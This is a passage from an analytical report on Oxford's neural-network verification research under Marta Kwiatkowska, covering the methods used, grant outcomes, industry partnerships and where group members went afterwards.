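where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying these values over all the weights gives the probability of one box, and adding up the separate boxes gives the lower bound.

To find boxes, the algorithm draws weights from the posterior, builds a box around each draw and checks it. The check resembles ordinary bound propagation, except that each layer multiplies one range of values by another. The smallest and largest products of two ranges occur at their endpoints, so the algorithm compares only four products for each weight. Linear bounds are tighter here too, but take longer to compute.

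Earlier methods estimated the same probability by sampling networks, which gives statistical confidence but no proof. Wicker and colleagues tested their method on a regression task, an aircraft collision-avoidance dataset and handwritten digits. They report computing useful bounds for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes.

That speed is impressive, but high probabilities are hard to certify because the probabilities for the individual weights are multiplied together. If a box covers 99.9% of the distribution of each weight, it covers 37% of the joint distribution of a thousand weights, and less than 0.005% for ten thousand. A single box that covers 90% of the distribution of a million weights must extend about 5.3 standard deviations on either side of every mean. The network has to be safe for every combination of weights in that box, which is realistic only if the posterior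 is narrow, and the Bayesian network is then close to an ordinary one.

The guarantee is also limited to the normal approximation, because nobody can compute the true posterior of such a network exactly. If the approximation is poor, a proof that P_safe is at least 0.95 doesn't show that 95% of the true posterior is safe.

P_safe can be lower than the probability of a safe output at every individual input. Suppose the output in the example must also be at least 0.72. Weights below 0.8 now fail at the reading 0.9, and weights above 1.2 still fail at 1.1. The probability of a safe output is at least 0.977 for any single reading, but only weights between 0.8 and 1.2 are safe for all readings, so P_safe is 0.954. An attacker who sees which network is in use before choosing the reading succeeds with probability 0.046.

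A Bayesian network often makes its decision by averaging the outputs of many networks. P_safe can also give a lower bound on this average. If "safe" means that a network gives the correct class a score above 0.6, and P_safe is at least 0.9, then the average score is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, as long as scores can't be negative. If the scores of all classes add up to one, the correct class still has the highest average score.

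Later papers applied the approach to sequences of decisions. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska worked with Nicola Paoletti and Alessandro Abate on systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. Laurenti has since continued this research at Delft.

### Finding the inputs that lead to an output

Most verifiers start from a set of inputs and compute limits on the outputs. Computing a preimage works in reverse, starting from a set of outputs and finding all the inputs for which the network gives an output in that set. In the earlier alarm example with a threshold of 0.05, a standard verifier would report only that the property fails, whereas the preimage shows that the alarm stays silent for readings from 0.9 to 1.05.

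Computing the exact set of inputs that lead to a required output, called the preimage, takes time exponential in the number of neurons. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) instead computes part of the preimage and proves that every input in that part leads to the required output. Its algorithm combines linear bounds with repeated splitting.

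The alarm network shows how. Its output is f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x), and the alarm is silent when f(x) ≤ 0.2. Suppose the reading can now be anything from 0 to 2. The second ReLU is simply x, but the first can be on or off. Between 0 and 2 it never exceeds 1.5x, the straight line joining its values at the two ends, so f(x) is at most 1.5x − x = 0.5x. That is no more than 0.2 for readings up to 0.4, which the algorithm can therefore certify. It then splits the range in half and calculates a tighter line for each half:

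| Readings | Upper limit on ReLU(2x − 1) | Upper limit on f(x) | Certified silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.5x | 0.5x | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2x − 1 | x − 1 | 1 to 1.2 |

One split raises the certified share from 20% to 60%, which in this case is the whole preimage.

With several inputs, each linear bound cuts the input region along a flat surface, and the certified part is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The algorithm uses random sampling to estimate which region has the largest uncertified part of the preimage, and splits that one next. It can split on an input, trying each one and keeping the split that certifies the most volume, or on a ReLU, choosing the one that divides the region most evenly. It also adjusts the slopes of the bounds to enlarge the polytopes. A user can stop it at any time and keep a valid answer.

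Because the polytopes don't overlap, their volumes add up to a guaranteed proportion. Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property as the claim that at least a fraction p of the inputs in a region lead to the required output. Sampling guides the search, but the algorithm computes the volume exactly before it accepts a claim. They prove that the algorithm is sound, and that it is complete when it splits on ReLUs.

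The main comparison used nine small networks for VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots on vertical manoeuvres. The exact method took an average of 6,363 seconds and returned 131 polytopes. The new method took 11 seconds and covered 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes. On a parking task with two inputs, the new method covered 95.7% of the preimage in 1.2 seconds, while the exact method took 3,111 seconds. Invprop, which Kotha and colleagues developed at about the same time, covered 92.1% of that preimage in 2.6 seconds, but its software handled only two inputs.

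Larger problems show where the method starts to struggle:

| Task | Polytopes | Estimated share of preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart, widest range tested | 32 | 76.5% | 27 s |
| Lunar lander, widest range tested | 159 | 75.0% | 135 s |
| Dubins rejoin (formation flying), widest range tested | 1,002 | 57.6% | 1,267 s |
| Handwritten digit, each pixel changed by up to 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 122 s |
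| The same, up to 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 306 s |
| The same, up to 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 507 s |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The team knew of no earlier attempt to compute preimages for these digit images, so reaching 75% at 0.08 was progress. The collapse at 0.09 shows that such methods can reach their limit suddenly. The position of a change matters too. When every pixel in a small patch could take any value, the algorithm covered the entire preimage for a 6 by 6 patch in a corner, but only 38.2% for a 4 by 4 patch in the centre.

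In one comparison, α,β-CROWN could not determine within its five-minute limit whether a digit was safe against changes of up to 0.04. The new algorithm covered 100% of that region in three seconds. The 100% is an estimate from random samples, so a tiny uncovered part could still contain an adversarial example.

The exact proportions come from problems with few inputs. In one VCAS scenario, the other aircraft is below and descending while the pilot's aircraft is level or climbing, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". The team proved in 5.6 seconds that the network gives this advice in at least 90.8% of these situations. On the parking task, they proved a proportion of 95.2%.

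A proportion like this treats all inputs as equally likely. If real encounters between aircraft cluster in the other 9.2%, the network could fail far more often than the figure suggests. The figure is even less useful against an attacker, who will look for the inputs that fail. The method is therefore better suited to estimating accidental failures, but even then an engineer would need to know how often each situation arises.

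The group continued this work after the main paper. CORDIS's list of the project's outputs, *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, includes a longer 2025 article and software, both called PREMAP, and another 2025 paper on making the approximation more efficient.

### How many examples robust learning needs

Pascale Gourdeau, a doctoral student whom the grant partly supported, studied with Varun Kanade, Kwiatkowska and James Worrell whether a learner can become robust from a reasonable number of examples. This question comes before verification, which checks a network after training. The number of examples a learner needs is called the sample complexity.

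In their setting, inputs are strings of n bits, and an adversary can flip up to ρ bits after training. Under the "exact-in-the-ball" notion of robustness, the learner fails on an input if the adversary can turn it into a string for which the learned rule gives the wrong answer. Unlike local robustness, this notion requires the rule to change its answer when flipping a bit changes the correct answer.

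The first result was negative. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, proved that, without assumptions about where the examples come from, no nontrivial class of rules is robustly learnable, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. A two-bit example shows why. Suppose the true rule is either "answer yes if the first bit is 1" or "answer yes if the second bit is 1", and every example is 00 or 11. Both rules fit any amount of this data, but they disagree on 01, which is one flip away from either example. Whatever the learner answers on 01 is wrong under one of the two rules. If that rule is the true one, the adversary can defeat the learner on every input by changing it to 01, even if the learner's ordinary error rate is zero.

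The team therefore assumed that examples are spread fairly evenly over all strings, and asked how strong the adversary could be. They started with monotone conjunctions, which are rules whose answer is "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the list has 40 bits. A random string satisfies the rule about once in a trillion, so a learner will almost certainly see only "no" examples, and always answering "no" is nearly perfect on random strings. But on average 20 of the 40 bits are already 1, so an adversary who can flip 20 bits can turn about 56% of random strings into ones where the correct answer is "yes".

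A cleverer learner has the same problem. If the list could be either of two separate sets of 40 bits, the data look the same in both cases, and any answer the learner gives on such a string is wrong in one of them. So the adversary succeeds on more than a quarter of inputs for at least one of the two lists.

More generally, monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples if the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of n, but not if it grows faster. Within that limit, a rule is either short enough to learn from the data or so long that the adversary can rarely make a random string satisfy it. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022), by the same four researchers, extended the learnability result to decision lists, which are chains of "if this, answer that" rules.

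A learner that can ask questions could solve the two-bit puzzle by asking for the correct answer at 01. With 40 bits, nearly every string close to an example also has the answer "no", so asking about individual strings reveals little. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) proves that such questions don't raise the threshold for conjunctions on uniformly distributed examples. The team also studied a stronger question, in which the learner asks whether its rule is correct everywhere within ρ flips of an example and, if not, where it fails. This makes some classes of rules robustly learnable under any distribution, but not if ρ is smaller than the number of bits the adversary can flip. A verifier could answer this question only if someone had already written down the correct rule, and people can't do that for tasks such as recognising a cat.

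These theorems don't give a number for any real network, whose inputs and rules are far more complicated. They are useful because they show that a lack of robustness can come from the data rather than from a poor training method. The grant deserves only part of the credit for them, because the first paper appeared in September 2019, the month before the project began, although the project's list includes the paper's 2021 journal version. Gourdeau collected the work in her thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

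### The rest of the programme and the four objectives

Much of the remaining work concerned games, causality and trust. Parker, Norman, Santos and Kwiatkowska extended PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for systems with competing or cooperating agents, to games in which players move at the same time and chance affects the outcome. The tool can compute equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and choose the one with the highest total reward or the fairest division. Yan and others added players that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. Wang used probabilistic circuits, models that allow fast exact calculation, to bound how badly a decision rule can perform when someone intervenes in the process that produces its data. The work on trust included an economic game between people and a program with a model of human-like decision making, and a planning method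 that accounts for a person's trust in a robot.

CORDIS lists about 130 outputs, including ten doctoral theses from 2020 to 2023 and several releases of PRISM. That is a lot for one grant, but the list is generous and includes Min Wu's 2020 thesis, which she began in 2015, and a study of occupational bias in language models, which is far from the grant's central aims.

The group got its best results on the first objective, producing new guarantees for Bayesian networks, a practical way to compute preimages, and methods for certifying individual fairness, which requires a network to treat similar people similarly. Most of this work is for checking existing networks. The group did less on generating correct ones, though Wicker and others published a training method with certified robustness in 2021.

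The second objective was partly met. PRISM-games became a strong tool for multi-agent systems, including ones with neural networks, but the models of beliefs and trust were mostly developed separately. Maciej Olejnik's software for cognitive agents, for example, was released on its own. A 2024 paper by Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Santos covers games in which expectations affect rewards, but the word "Towards" in its title suggests that this work is still preliminary.

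There is little sign of work on the third objective, a compositional framework for agents with beliefs and goals. Wang's work on compositional inference concerned probabilistic circuits, not systems of agents. For the fourth objective, the group released plenty of software and worked through many examples, but these were mostly standard benchmarks. No title in the list mentions accountability or blame, the subject of one of the original studentships.

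Kwiatkowska's team acknowledged part of this gap. The CORDIS report to March 2024, the latest on the site as of February 2026, still lists as future work both neuro-symbolic techniques, which combine neural networks with logical reasoning, and integrating cognitive aspects into games. The neuro-symbolic work was further along than this suggests, because the group had already published several papers on games with neural perception.

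The outputs from 2025 and 2026 don't close the rest of the gap. They include work on exact verification of graph neural networks, learning to imitate experts whose choices are influenced by hidden factors, and logics for agents acting under time limits. Others concern language models. One tests whether the models still understand a program after someone rewrites it without changing what it does, and another looks for ways to train models on human feedback without giving people a reason to misreport their preferences.

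## What did industry and other public funders want from this research?

FUN2MODEL followed Kwiatkowska's own research plan. Her group's other grants brought in companies and public bodies with practical problems. Proofs about neural networks were only a small part of what these partners wanted.

### Mobile Autonomy and Oxbotica

Besides Nissan, BP and Network Rail, the partners in the Mobile Autonomy robotics grant included Ricardo, Amey, the UK Space Agency and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, according to The Engineer. One planned flagship project covered self-driving cars and small passenger pods. Another covered the inspection of roads, railways, and nuclear and chemical plants, which might greatly reduce the cost of dismantling old nuclear sites and North Sea installations.

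Much of the planned research was about mapping and navigation, but Paul Newman, who led the grant, also named two problems related to verification: unusual events happen too rarely for engineers to learn much from them, and a robot needs some way to measure how well it is performing. Verification could help with the first problem because a proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones.

The grant paid for Xiaowei Huang's and Wenjie Ruan's posts, but there is little sign that the partners influenced the verification work. Four academics wrote the 2016 paper on car images and tested their method on public image collections. Only the collection of German traffic signs was obviously connected to a partner's business.

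Newman and Ingmar Posner founded Oxbotica, now called Oxa, in September 2014 to sell software for driverless vehicles. By the end of 2020 it had 170 staff, and the companies using, licensing or trying out its software included Ford, Nissan and Toyota. Oxford's engineers gave the robotics grant part of the credit in their case study for REF 2021, the national assessment of university research. The case study dates the grant to 2010, but this is probably a mistake, since the team was recruiting postdocs for a new five-year grant in February 2015. If so, the grant came too late to help found Oxbotica, though it could have helped the company grow.

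The case study credits Oxford with maps that vehicles can update quickly, ways of recognising a place in any weather, and a design for connecting software modules. It doesn't mention neural network verification, and its references are about navigation and detecting objects in laser scans.

This omission is weak evidence that Oxbotica never used verification. The case study covers only research in Engineering Science up to 2016. Kwiatkowska works in Computer Science, where the first verification paper appeared in October 2016, so the case study could have left out her work even if Oxbotica had used it.

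Oxbotica and the government were also working on a different kind of assurance, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Newman helped the Department for Transport with a code of practice and a safety case. Oxbotica then joined the steering group for PAS 1881:2020, a British specification for safety cases in trials of automated vehicles. A robustness proof could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but there is no sign that Oxbotica used one from Oxford.

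### Legal contracts

The next partnership was with Genie AI, a start-up whose contract editor, SuperDrafter, learned from confidential documents and made suggestions to lawyers. Genie AI promoted it as a way to save time. At a Barclays event, 61 lawyers voted that it made drafting 52% more efficient.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of EPSRC and Innovate UK, awarded £1.5 million to a consortium of Genie AI, Barclays, the law firm Withers, Oxford and Imperial College London, according to the University of Oxford's *LegalTech startup Genie AI raises £2M to empower lawyers with collective knowledge*. The partners wanted to get access to confidential data and to understand why a model makes a decision. Imperial would remove identifying details from contracts, and Oxford would contribute its research on robust recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time. Mondaq's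 *Withers In Pioneering Machine Learning Legal Tech Project* describes Oxford's task as helping to "explain and control" the decisions. Genie AI also reported an £800,000 grant from UKRI. If this was its share of the £1.5 million, the other four partners shared about £700,000.

The project employed Min Wu as a postdoc from 2019 to 2021. She worked on explaining models that process language, according to the University of Oxford's page *Min Wu*. Of the publications listed there, the closest to the partners' problem is about robustness. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020), Wu, Emanuele La Malfa and four others took an idea from the group's work on images and applied it to text.

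A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses usually have similar lists. Here the maximal safe radius applies to these numbers instead of to pixels. If every synonym of "terminate" lies within that radius, swapping in a synonym cannot change how the model classifies a clause.

The team compared ordinary word lists with "counter-fitted" ones, which place synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart. In one set of results with five numbers per word, the average safe distance was 0.035 for the counter-fitted lists and 0.018 for the ordinary ones. With 100 numbers per word, it was 0.003 for both. If no other word lies within the safe distance, the guarantee doesn't cover any real edit.

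Robustness and explanation overlap, because finding the words that can change a decision shows what the decision depends on. But a lawyer who asks why the editor suggested a clause needs to know more than how far the text can vary without changing the suggestion.

Oxford's announcement said that SuperDrafter would benefit from the project's algorithms in future. Business Manchester's *Genie AI awarded nearly 200k Innovate UK grant* (2023) reported that when Genie AI won another grant that year, it cited the two-year project with Oxford and Imperial as a sign of its academic standards. That shows the company valued the association, but not that it used Oxford's methods.

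### A bank's decisions

The Framework for Responsible Adoption of AI in the Financial Services Industry (FAIR) was a partnership between HSBC and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science. It ran from 1 December 2021 to 30 November 2026 (University of Oxford, *FAIR*). Lukasz Szpruch, of the University of Edinburgh and the Turing Institute, led the research (University of Edinburgh, *Lukasz Szpruch is the PI for FAIR*). FAIR's affiliates included Microsoft, Accenture and the Mozilla Foundation (University of Oxford, *New Prosperity Partnership to drive responsible AI adoption across UK financial sector*).

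FAIR was one of eight new Prosperity Partnerships, an EPSRC scheme for research led by businesses. EPSRC, businesses and universities put almost £60 million into the eight, according to Electronics Cooling's *Digital roads among eight new prosperity partnerships* (2021). That is an average of about £7.5 million each, but Oxford's pages don't give FAIR's total or the university's share.

The FAIR team thought the financial industry already had plenty of principles for trustworthy AI but lacked a way to put them into practice, especially when they conflict. For example, testing an algorithm for fairness may require more sensitive data about customers, and explaining how a system works may help people exploit it. One of the team's six research areas was "validation and certification methods". The others included privacy, synthetic data, and the connection between individual risks and risks to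 the whole financial system.

Two members of Kwiatkowska's group worked on FAIR: Minghao Liu, a postdoc from 2024 to June 2026, and Daqian Shao, a doctoral student. The University of Oxford's list of her group members includes no earlier FAIR postdoc, so Oxford's verification work on the project may have started late.

Liu's work on graph neural networks suits a bank well because these networks process connected items, such as accounts linked by payments. Each layer updates an item's values using the item's previous values and a combination of its neighbours' values, which may be their sum, maximum or mean.

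Suppose a simple detector flags an account when the combined risk score of the accounts paying into it is above 0.5. Two accounts, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, pay into it. A fraudster can add or remove one link:

| Change | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Remove the account with score 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remove the account with score 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
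| Add an account with score 0 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

If the detector uses the mean, the fraudster can escape only by adding a harmless account. A verifier that checked only removals would therefore classify the detector as robust.

Existing exact verifiers for graph neural networks handled only networks that combine information from neighbouring nodes by summing it, and their software considered only the removal of links. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, added support for networks that use the mean or maximum, and for attacks that add links. Their tool, GNNEV, creates a yes-or-no variable for each link that an attacker may change. It limits the number of link changes, in total and around each node, and the amount by which each attribute can change. A solver looks for a permitted set of changes that gives another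 class a score at least as high as that of the predicted class. If none exists, the prediction is robust.

GNNEV adds layers one at a time, working backwards from the output. At first it allows the earlier layers to produce any values within computed limits. If no attack works even with this extra freedom, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNEV adds another layer and checks again.

Liu and colleagues tested GNNEV on six datasets, including two fraud datasets from Amazon and Yelp. It outperformed the previous exact tool on tasks that classify individual items and was competitive on tasks that classify whole graphs. Scale could still be a problem for a bank, because the number of yes-or-no variables can grow with the square of the number of items that can influence a decision. If 1,000 accounts can influence a decision, verifying it could require a million variables.

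Shao's work with Lukas Fesser and Kwiatkowska is less directly connected to finance. In *STR-Cert* (2024), they developed a way to certify networks that read text in photographs, and noted that banks use such networks to extract information from documents.

One type of text reader predicts a sequence of letters and blanks, then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. Both "ffly" and "flly" become "fly", so changing one prediction may not change the final word. The verifier must therefore check every combination of predictions that an attacker might cause. STR-Cert finds these combinations by computing linear bounds on the network's scores. Its creators tested it on six datasets and believed it was the first method to certify either text readers or the Vision Transformer, a widely used type of image network.

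### The European network

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began in September 2022 with 26 research institutions and companies. The EU provided about €7.5 million, and the UK and Switzerland another €2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022).

The UK was then outside Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, so the British government guaranteed British participants' funding. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* lists Oxford as a participant but gives no EU contribution, and Oxford's page omits the amount the UK paid. For comparison, the University of Birmingham received £433,595, according to UKRI's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*.

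The ELSA network wanted to remove obstacles to using AI in health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing. Its three "grand challenges" were robustness guarantees and certification, private and robust learning across organisations, and meaningful human oversight, according to the University of Oxford's *ELSA*.

Francisco Quinzan held Oxford's ELSA post from 2023 to 2025. ELSA funding also supported the group's research on preimages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged both ELSA and FUN2MODEL in a 2023 paper, as did *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). The 2025 paper includes experiments in which some inputs are more likely than others, which addresses a weakness of the earlier guarantees.

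The European Commission extended ELSA to August 2026, partly to meet the need for research on foundation models (large networks that developers adapt for many tasks), according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster research benefits from extension to European AI centre of excellence*. ELSA (2026) lists a study with SaferAI, a nonprofit, on how AI affects cybersecurity risks, and a related project on foundation models that handle several kinds of data. Oxford's closest known link to this newer work was Pedro Orvalho's visit from October to December 2025. In *ELSA Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!* (2025), Orvalho announced that he planned to work with Kwiatkowska on verifying robots that use language models.

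### Did sponsors choose the problems?

These projects overlapped with the ERC grant mainly on robustness. ELSA's first challenge was very close to FUN2MODEL's first objective, and FAIR included certification among its research areas. The partnerships put much more emphasis on privacy, but Imperial (in the Genie AI project) and Warwick (in FAIR) did at least some of that work. Games between agents with beliefs and goals were central to the ERC grant but not to any of the partnerships.

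A sponsor may influence only the case studies, so that researchers apply an existing method to new data, or it may influence the problem itself, so that they have to prove something different or develop a new method. ELSA appears to have had little effect on even the case studies in the preimage research. *PREMAP* (2024), a later version of the method, used the same parking and aircraft tasks as the 2023 paper, although aviation was not among ELSA's six uses.

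The work on text and graphs required new mathematics to handle predictions that merge into words and averages over a changing set of neighbours. But the basic property the group wanted to prove was still local robustness, which it had studied in images since 2016. The sponsors may have influenced which networks the group verified, but they don't seem to have changed that goal.

Even this influence is uncertain. FUN2MODEL partly supported La Malfa's doctorate on robustness for language, and its list of outputs includes exact verification of graph neural networks. The group might have moved into both areas without Genie AI or HSBC.

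Recruitment for FAIR also suggests that Kwiatkowska's group brought its own interests to the project. A University of Oxford advertisement for a FAIR postdoc mentioned robustness in financial systems, but the suggested topics included Bayesian methods, probabilistic circuits and systems of several learning agents. All three were already part of FUN2MODEL.

UKRI's rules for the 2027 round require businesses and academics to create and carry out Prosperity Partnerships together. If similar rules applied in 2021, HSBC helped set FAIR's overall aims but did not necessarily choose Oxford's part. The original proposals and project plans would show who suggested graphs, and when.

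Data and requirements from the partners would be even better evidence of what they wanted. None of GNNEV's test datasets came from HSBC, and all three of its creators worked at Oxford. Anyone using the tool against fraud must decide which links a criminal could add and how many, and a bank could estimate these limits from past cases. If HSBC had supplied them, it would have helped define the problem that Oxford solved.

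## Where did the Oxford students and postdocs go?

Kwiatkowska's grants paid for temporary posts, so nearly everyone who worked on them needed another job afterwards. The University of Oxford's list of her group, as of November 2025, includes 26 people who were still there or whose doctorate or post ended in 2017 or later. Fourteen came as doctoral students, and five of those also held postdocs in the group. The other twelve had trained elsewhere and joined as postdocs.

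| Name | Role and years | Funder on the list | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Laurenti | Student 2014–18, postdoc 2019–21 | FUN2MODEL (postdoc) | Delft |
| Max Whitby | Student 2015–19 | – | – |
| Min Wu | Student 2015–20, postdoc 2019–21 | Innovate UK (postdoc) | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Gabriel Santos | Student 2015–21, postdoc 2020–25 | FUN2MODEL (postdoc) | On the Oxford list in November 2025 |
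| Andrea Patane | Student 2017–21, postdoc 2020–21 | Marie Curie fellowship and doctoral training centre; FUN2MODEL (postdoc) | Assistant professor, Trinity College Dublin |
| Rhiannon Falconmore | Student 2017–22 | FUN2MODEL (part) | – |
| Maciej Olejnik | Student 2017–22 | – | – |
| Pascale Gourdeau | Student 2017–23 | FUN2MODEL (part) | – |
| Matthew Wicker | Student 2018–22, postdoc 2021–22 | FUN2MODEL (postdoc) | Lecturer, Imperial College London |
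| Clare Lyle | Student 2018–22 | – | DeepMind (in 2024) |
| Benjie Wang | Student 2019–23 | FUN2MODEL | Postdoc, UCLA |
| Emanuele La Malfa | Student 2019–23 | FUN2MODEL (part) | Oxford and the Institute for Decentralized AI |
| Elias Benussi | Student 2020–22 | FUN2MODEL | – |
| Hjalmar Wijk | Student 2020–22 | – | Researcher, METR |
| Xiaowei Huang | Postdoc 2015–17 | Mobile Robotics, VERIWARE | Liverpool |
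| Maria Svorenova | Postdoc 2015–17 | Mobile Robotics, VERIWARE | – |
| Morteza Lahijanian | Postdoc 2015–18 | Mobile Robotics, VERIWARE | – |
| Wenjie Ruan | Postdoc 2017–19 | Mobile Robotics | Exeter |
| Agnieszka Zbrzezny | Postdoc 2019–20 | Mobile Robotics | – |
| Rui Yan | Postdoc 2021–24 | FUN2MODEL | – |
| Pian Yu | Postdoc 2022–24 | FUN2MODEL | Lecturer, University College London |
| Xiyue Zhang | Postdoc 2022–24 | FUN2MODEL | Lecturer, Bristol |
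| Francisco Quinzan | Postdoc 2023–25 | ELSA | On the Oxford list in November 2025 |
| Radek Piórkowski | Postdoc 2024–25 | FUN2MODEL | On the Oxford list in November 2025 |
| Rajarshi Roy | Postdoc 2024–25 | FUN2MODEL | On the Oxford list in November 2025 |
| Minghao Liu | Postdoc 2024–26 | FAIR | On the Oxford list in November 2025 |

A dash under "Funder" means the list doesn't name a funder. A dash in the last column means the person's later career hasn't been checked yet.

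### What the numbers can and can't show

Not counting Laurenti, Huang and Ruan, nine people have a later post listed on their own or an employer's page, in a colleague's CV, in a seminar notice or as their address on a paper. Seven stayed in universities. Wicker, Patane, Zhang and Yu are lecturers or assistant professors, while Wu, Wang and La Malfa are researchers whose pages list no permanent post. Lyle joined a company, and Wijk joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Wicker, Patane, Wu and Zhang still do substantial work on verifying neural networks.

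Lecturers usually lead a group, although only Wicker's seminar notice explicitly mentions one. Including Huang and Ruan, who went on to lead groups at Liverpool and Exeter, at least six of the 26 have reached that stage.

These figures probably exaggerate how many people stayed in academia, because lecturers have public pages that list their research, while someone who joins a bank or a start-up may not. Five of the fourteen students have not been checked yet. If all five went to companies, the number in industry would rise from one to six.

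Four out of nine also sounds like a low rate of staying in verification, but many people on the list never specialised in it. Whitby's thesis was about chemical reactions and Laurenti's about molecular systems. Only five of the twelve thesis titles on the list mention robustness: those of Wu, Patane, Wicker, La Malfa and Gourdeau. The first three still work on verification and La Malfa has mostly moved to language models, so three of the four with confirmed posts have stayed. (Wijk and Benussi have no thesis title on the list, and both left after about two years.)

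There are also no comparison figures from other universities' verification groups, which produce lecturers too, so nobody can tell whether Oxford's alumni did unusually well. Job titles don't show intellectual influence either. Better evidence of influence is what people worked on afterwards and whether they built on methods from Oxford.

### Wicker, Patane and Wu

Wicker is a lecturer at Imperial and a research associate at the Alan Turing Institute, according to STAI CDT (2025), a doctoral training centre that invited him to speak. At Oxford he was a Google DeepMind scholar, a source of support missing from the group's list. He now studies attacks on a network's training data (data poisoning) as well as on its inputs.

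In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues calculate a range for each weight that contains every value training could produce, however an attacker changes the data within stated limits. They then check how all the networks with weights in those ranges behave. They name Wicker's 2020 method for Bayesian networks among the closest to theirs, but their method has to follow the whole training process to find the ranges for poisoned data.

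The network y = wx has one weight, w, and four training examples, each with input 1 and target 1. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average target. An attacker can change one target by up to 0.4, so the average lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Training step | Weight without an attack | True range under attack | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
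| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.788 to 0.963 | 0.638 to 1.113 |

Suppose the output for input 1 must not exceed 1. Interval arithmetic can prove this for every permitted attack after two training steps, but not after three, even though it is still true. The calculated ranges become too wide because interval arithmetic again combines values that never occur together, and the excess carries over from each step to the next. Real training takes far more than three steps, so the team also uses mixed-integer programming, in which a solver handles yes-or-no choices together with ordinary numbers, to get tighter ranges.

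The same approach can bound the effect of deleting someone's data from the training set or replacing it with someone else's, which is the central question in differential privacy. Tobias Lorenz, who visited Kwiatkowska's group from September 2023 to February 2024, led similar research on poisoning. Sosnin and colleagues regard his work as a narrower case of theirs. He was a visitor rather than a member, so the count of 26 leaves out this connection.

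Patane is an assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin, where he focuses on fairness, privacy and interpretability, and on Bayesian methods for medical uses of deep learning. His interest in medicine predates his doctorate. He published with Kwiatkowska on pacemakers in 2015, two years before he became her student. He still works with Wicker. ML Anthology's *Wicker, Matthew Robert* lists a 2025 paper by the two of them and others on networks that remain robust after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and computation.

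Wu, who helped create DLV, is now a postdoc at Stanford with Clark Barrett, whose *Reluplex* team criticised DLV. Wu says in *Min Wu PhD* that she, Barrett, Guy Katz and others wrote Marabou 2.0 (2024), a verifier that grew out of Reluplex.

Her own projects at Stanford use verifiers to explain decisions, continuing an interest from her postdoc on the Genie AI project. In VeriX (2023), an explanation is a set of inputs that, if kept the same, guarantees that no permitted change to the others can alter the decision. For example, suppose a program flags a payment when 3a + b is above 2.5. The payment has a = 1 and b = 0.5, and either number may change by up to 0.4. If a stays at 1, the total is at least 3.1, so the program always flags the payment. If only b stays fixed, the total can fall to 2.3. The explanation is therefore a. For a neural network, a verifier has to prove that the decision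 can't change each time the method considers leaving out an input, so the explanation comes with a proof but can take a lot of computation.

### Zhang and Yu

Zhang and Yu both became lecturers, but Oxford deserves less credit for their training because both already had doctorates when they arrived. Zhang completed hers in 2022 under Meng Sun, according to the University of Oxford's *Xiyue Zhang*. Yu had a doctorate from KTH in Stockholm and had done more than a year of postdoctoral research there.

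Zhang is one of the clearest examples of a FUN2MODEL postdoc taking the research to a new university. Her publications at Bristol follow directly from her work on the project, and include the long article on preimages, a paper on certifying Bayesian networks, and a 2026 paper on verifying robustness while preserving privacy. The University of Bristol's page *Dr Xiyue Zhang* also lists her as principal investigator of a project on probabilistic robustness from September 2026 to September 2028.

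Yu's research is further from neural network verification. *Pian Yu* describes work on planning and control for robots, including robots that cooperate with people. Formal methods are important here too, but they usually check whether a plan meets its requirements. Yu worked on coordinating several robots before coming to Oxford.

### La Malfa, Wang and Lyle

La Malfa's thesis was about robustness in language processing, and he has since turned to evaluating large language models. His recent papers give two affiliations, Oxford and the Institute for Decentralized AI. According to the institute's *come to oxford stanford to work on decentralized ai security*, it is a Cosmos Institute project with money from the AI Safety Fund. It works on AI systems spread across several parties.

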